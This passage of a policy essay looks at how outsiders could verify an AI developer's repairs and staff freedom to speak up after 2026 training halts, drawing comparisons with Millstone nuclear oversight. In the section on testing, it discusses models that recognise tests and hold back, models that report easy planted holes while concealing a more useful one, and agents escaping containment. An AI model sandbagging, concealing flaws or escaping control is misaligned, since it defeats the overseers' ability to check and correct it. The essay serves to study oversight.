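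At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess particular systems. The proposal describes this as the best current practice and cites METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first examples. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and assess the organization more broadly. The proposal recommends this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

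In the invented case, outsiders who only read the developer's repair records would be at roughly AAL-1. If they could also access the systems, run their own tests and question staff, they would be closer to AAL-2. They might still not notice if the developer showed them clean environments while running its agents elsewhere.

Whether this is good enough depends on why the developer halted. AAL-2 could provide strong evidence about a previously careless company that was now cooperating, but it would be less convincing for one that had hidden earlier incidents. The NRC could demand sworn answers from Millstone's licensee and fine it, whereas an AI verifier without a regulator's backing would have less reason to accept a company's word.

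Brundage and colleagues found that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Most assessments measure what a model can do at one point in time, and few examine the safeguards around it. The failures behind the 2026 pauses were largely in those safeguards, so verifiers would have little experience with the repairs a halted developer would most need checked.

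### Whose rules would the verifier apply?

The most basic objection is that AI developers have no agreed design basis. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), acknowledged that leading AI companies "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks. A verifier could therefore confirm that a company had followed its own rule perfectly even if the rule was weak.

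OpenAI has since proposed shared standards that would require a developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards when a model was about to pass a set level of capability. It wants to base these levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

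However, Millstone's design basis was also deficient, and the licensee had to re-establish it for all 88 systems as part of its own review. An AI developer could likewise write down its requirements during a halt and have a regulator approve them before the outside check began. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, and that body might produce common rules. Written requirements would work best for containment, where a rule such as "no agent can reach the internet" has a clear meaning. They would work less well for alignment, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is sufficiently aligned.

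### How long would a result stay valid?

A reactor's pipes usually stay in place, but AI developers constantly change their software. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. A new tool, a different filter or a changed alert threshold can alter the risk even if the model stays the same.

In the invented case, if each environment took 80 hours to examine, a team of six working 40-hour weeks would need about 13 weeks for the sample of 40. If staff changed a random 5% of the 400 environments each week, nearly half would have changed at least once by the time the team finished.

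A halt makes the problem easier to manage, because the developer can freeze its environments while outsiders examine them, much as Anthropic stopped changes to its production environments for about a month in April 2026. Raheja and colleagues also had a useful rule for unfinished work. If Sargent & Lundy's reviewers reached a system the licensee had not finished checking, they had to stop that part of the review and tell nobody outside their firm, which kept the licensee from learning where they were looking.

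After the restart, Brundage and colleagues would have each finding lapse automatically when the conditions attached to it no longer held. They would combine automated monitoring of fast-changing software with new reviews after major changes or incidents. Automated monitoring would detect a changed setting, but someone would still have to judge whether the change mattered. The outsiders' review of how the developer controls changes would therefore be even more important than it was at Millstone.

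### What if the model knows it is being tested?

Unlike a valve under inspection, an AI model may recognize a test and behave differently. This could undermine tests of the model and also some checks of the developer's controls. If the models that OpenAI uses to attack its own barriers recognized the exercise and held back, their failure to escape would be weak evidence that the barriers worked.

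The outsiders can avoid much of this problem by testing the barriers in ways that don't depend on a model's cooperation. They can run an automated connection test and have human attackers look for routes the test would miss. They could also plant holes to see whether the attacking models report them. But even if the models found all ten of ten planted holes, they could still be missing up to about a quarter of similar ones, at 95% confidence. A model might also report the easy holes and conceal a more useful one.

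Monitoring is easier to check because outsiders can use records of what agents have done. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting a concern. A verifier could run the new monitor on records of the July attack mixed with records of harmless work, then count the missed attacks and false alarms. The verifier should also test the monitor on records its designers have not seen, since they may have adjusted it to recognize the July attack.

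### Secrets and specialists

An AI developer has good reason to keep details of its models and security systems secret. Sargent & Lundy could post findings online within days, but publishing an unrepaired software flaw could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors examine the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality agreements. Regulators could receive the full report, and the public could receive a shorter one. Checking containment would reveal fewer commercial secrets than many other assessments, because a verifier can test whether an environment is sealed without learning how the developer trained the model inside it.

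Under the terms of Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, as Mowshowitz describes them, Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if it establishes the facts independently or OpenAI formally attests to them. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to confirm accurate statements, though a sworn answer to a regulator would be stronger evidence.

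The shortage of independent specialists is harder to solve. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, led policy research at OpenAI, and some of the institute's first $7.5 million came from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Contributors to the auditing proposal include staff of METR and Apollo, which would benefit if audits became more common. These ties show how small the field is, but they do not make the proposal wrong, and people who have worked inside AI companies may know best where to look.

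Apollo's work is also much smaller in scale. Apollo plans to have six people at OpenAI for four months, or roughly 4,000 hours if they work full time. That is about one-fortieth of the hours Sargent & Lundy spent on Unit 3. Apollo isn't trying to check everything OpenAI does, and automated tests should reduce the work, but a comprehensive check would probably need a much larger team.

OpenAI has also assigned its outside assessors to other questions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, and Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help analyse and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of these assignments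 is mainly about containment, although containment failures led to the pauses.

Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors, making them disclose financial ties and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditing and the companies they audit. They also suggest combining several firms in one team, which could ease the shortage considerably because many of the repairs involve ordinary networks, accounts and logs. Security engineers who usually work for banks or hospitals could check those without depending on AI companies for their income. They would need AI specialists mainly to judge what a capable agent might try.

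## Could outsiders show that an AI developer's staff can speak up?

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at about the time it resumed its most advanced training, on 1 October 2026. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The three say their dismissal has frightened former colleagues, while OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. At Millstone, the NRC could send Little Harbor to investigate a dispute like this and hear its findings at the same time as the licensee. No outsider has had that role at an AI developer.

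### Exit agreements, open letters and resignations

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law had offered him little protection. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks the employees feared involved nothing illegal. They asked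 AI companies for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts.

By 2026 many employees were speaking in public. In July about a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter asking the US government for regulation (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives". The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers, as writing that month that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

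Another of the three, Jasmine Wang, counted 1,386 signatures, including her own, on a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that she guessed this was 8–10% of all employees at the leading developers. The petition is good evidence that staff could discuss AI policy openly, but signing a letter with hundreds of colleagues is safer than telling a manager that his test environment is badly sealed. It is also weak evidence about the roughly 90% who didn't sign, who may have disagreed, not cared or been afraid.

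### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about the design of its models. Its security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. The researchers deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any.

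In accounts quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, the three say OpenAI gave them different reasons, none in writing. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Mikita Balesni says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. Wang says she was told she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked.

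OpenAI replied that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing secrets, and any company may punish a real leak. But a company that had retaliated would also deny it, so the denial doesn't help the remaining staff decide whether it is safe to speak.

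Even if the dismissals were justified, they could therefore silence people. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI was still writing its rules on working with outside investigators while the investigation was under way. They asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with such organizations. Korbak has said that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute and is reporting what others told him, so his account is more a reason to investigate than proof of widespread fear.

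A body like Millstone's Executive Review Board, but with an outside member, could have reviewed the dismissals before they took effect. It could have read OpenAI's evidence in confidence, compared it with the rules in force at the time, and asked whether OpenAI had punished other employees who used the same messaging app. If OpenAI was right, the review would have made its defense much more believable. A company can protect its secrets during such a review by suspending a suspected leaker's account immediately and deciding about the job later.

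A review would also have been useful in January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. They point out that almost nobody can prove whether such a dismissal is retaliation.

### What the law protects

| Measure | Who has protection | What they can report | Status |
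|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose work includes assessing or managing critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | In force since January 2026 |
| EU whistleblower rules | Employees, former employees and contractors | Breaches of the AI Act | Cover AI Act breaches from August 2026 |
| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees, former employees and contractors | Substantial and specific danger, security weaknesses, or breaches of federal law | Still pending on 5 November 2026 |

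SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report problems inside the company. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the company broke the law, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed which employees the law covers. A network engineer might notice an open internet connection before any safety specialist does, but not be covered.

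The law's definition of danger is also narrow. Sayidali and colleagues note that it covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who had warned in June that agents might escape from OpenAI's test environment would have had trouble showing that an escape could cause that much harm. The employee could instead have argued that OpenAI was breaking its own published safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow, but only if the framework covered that environment.

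SB 53 protects disclosures to the California attorney general, federal authorities and people with suitable authority inside the company. It does not list outside assessors such as METR. An employee who tells an assessor about a hidden problem may therefore have less protection than one who tells the attorney general, even if the company invited the assessor in. A legislature could fix this by also protecting disclosures to approved assessors.

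Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. Under the directive, an employer that dismisses someone after a report must show that the dismissal was not retaliation. But the act largely excludes work before release, so a report about an internal prototype may not concern a breach. An employee in San Francisco would also struggle to use European employment law against an American company.

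The federal bill would fill the largest gap, because it would protect people who warn about serious dangers that are not yet illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health, education, labor and pensions committee. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it remained pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

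Staff can report concerns to public authorities. New York's attorney general has invited workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. The portal resembles the NRC's system for receiving allegations, but the NRC could also inspect the plant and keep it shut.

### What developers have promised

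After the 2024 dispute, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which forbids retaliation and offers an anonymous hotline. Anthropic promised in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that staff could anonymously report breaches of it. Anthropic also said that any non-disparagement agreement it offered would not stop people from raising safety concerns.

These promises deal with the main complaints of 2024 but would not settle the disputes of 2026. OpenAI's policy protects people who raise concerns, but OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for something else. An outsider has to examine individual cases to find out whether a company keeps its promise.

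### What a review would need

Little Harbor could enter the site freely, interview workers in confidence and read the employee concerns program's files. AI developers now allow some of this, though for assessments of risk and not of the work environment:

| What a Millstone-style review would need | Position at AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Site access | Anthropic gives it to six METR researchers; OpenAI allowed escorted visits in its summer pilot |
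| Confidential interviews | METR has proposed them; Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR |
| Interviews with contractors | Not among the reported terms |
| Files on past complaints | Not among the reported terms |
| Outside review of dismissals before they take effect | Not among the reported terms |
| Repeated measurement of staff attitudes | Not among the reported terms |
| A public authority to receive allegations | Available in California, New York and the EU, but none can make resumption depend on the result |

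Anthropic's terms come closest, but METR cannot see legally privileged information or details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Both limits are understandable, but they would hamper a review of whether staff can speak up. Companies often have lawyers direct their investigations of complaints and dismissals, so the most useful files may be privileged. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had objected to new model architectures that might hide a model's reasoning. Without access to architecture details, a reviewer could not judge whether managers had answered such an objection properly.

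Interviews might also not be private. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the negotiations, says that AI companies had discussed having their own employees observe embedded assessors at work. This might protect trade secrets, but few people would tell an assessor that they fear their manager while a colleague was watching.

Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research can publish employees' statements that it can't confirm independently only if OpenAI attests to them. That rule is reasonable for claims about software, which Apollo can test, but not for a statement such as "I am afraid to object", where the employee is the main source of evidence and the employer is the party under suspicion. A reviewer would need permission to publish totals from confidential interviews without the company's confirmation.

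Contractors matter because they may be the first to notice a fault. Interviewing only Anthropic's employees, for example, would have left out the people at the outside organization whose test environment was connected to the internet. Two of the best-documented victims of retaliation at Millstone were contractors.

METR's researchers know how to evaluate models, but assessing whether staff can speak up would also require specialists in employment law and employee concerns, like those on Little Harbor's team. These specialists can come from outside the AI industry.

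### Would staff give honest answers?

Equity gives AI employees an unusually strong reason to keep quiet. Suppose an engineer receives $2 million in shares, a quarter of which become hers each year. If the company dismisses her after one year, she loses $1.5 million, even if she never signed a promise to stay silent. A report that the company's staff are afraid could also lower the value of the shares she keeps. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess, but that rule can't apply to the employees they interview.

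Senator Grassley has blamed restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements for discouraging disclosures (the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups back his bill). A reviewer could ask the company to waive those agreements in writing for anything staff say in an interview, which would remove the legal threat to staff but not the financial one.

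Small teams make anonymity difficult, as small work crews did at Millstone. A quotation about working with METR could identify Korbak, since that was his job. The reviewer can combine results from several teams, but this may hide a problem in one of them.

A coin toss protects individual answers better. Each employee secretly tosses a coin before answering whether they are afraid to raise a concern. Those who get heads say yes regardless, and those who get tails answer truthfully. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes came from the coin, but the reviewer can estimate the share of employees who are afraid. If 60% of employees say yes, about 50% did so because of the coin. The other 10% came from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of employees are afraid.

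The technique makes the estimate much less precise. With 300 respondents, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, compared with 4.5 if everyone answered a direct question honestly. With 1,000 respondents, it is about 6. The technique could therefore work across a large company but would reveal almost nothing about a team of eight.

Employees who want to build AI quickly may have little to object to, so they may honestly report that they feel free to speak. Their favorable answers can outweigh those of the few who have objections. A reviewer should therefore try to interview everyone who opposed a launch or reported a safety problem in the past year, along with people who recently left. Former employees have less to lose but may have grievances, so the reviewer should check their accounts against company records.

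### What would count as a pass?

Published ratings do little to show whether staff can speak up. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers in its summer 2025 AI Safety Index. Outside experts used public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. The index covered whistleblowing policies and found that only OpenAI had published its policy in full. A rating like this can compare companies' promises, but measuring safety culture requires asking staff.

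A company's score would mean more if it could be compared with other companies' scores, as Davis-Besse's was with the industry average in 2007. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. A reader commented on the report that companies could leave the process silently at any time. An assessor that depends on voluntary access has good reason not to rank companies, because those at the bottom might withdraw. A regulator could require all of them to take part and answer the same questions.

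A baseline is easier to obtain. If a reviewer had interviewed 200 randomly chosen OpenAI employees in September 2026 and another 200 in November, a statistical test would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share reluctant to speak up. With only 30 interviews each time, the chance would have been about 20%. A halted developer could take its first measurement at the start of the halt, but reluctance would probably fall somewhat afterward whatever managers did.

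Nobody has established what score would indicate that an AI developer is safe enough to resume, so a regulator would do better to set conditions about particular cases. For example, the reviewer could find out who noticed each fault behind the halt, whom they told and what happened next. If several people at OpenAI had objected to the gaps in its monitoring and managers had ignored them, a confidential hotline would not fix the problem. If employees had noticed the gaps and kept quiet, the reviewer would need to learn why before the company resumed.
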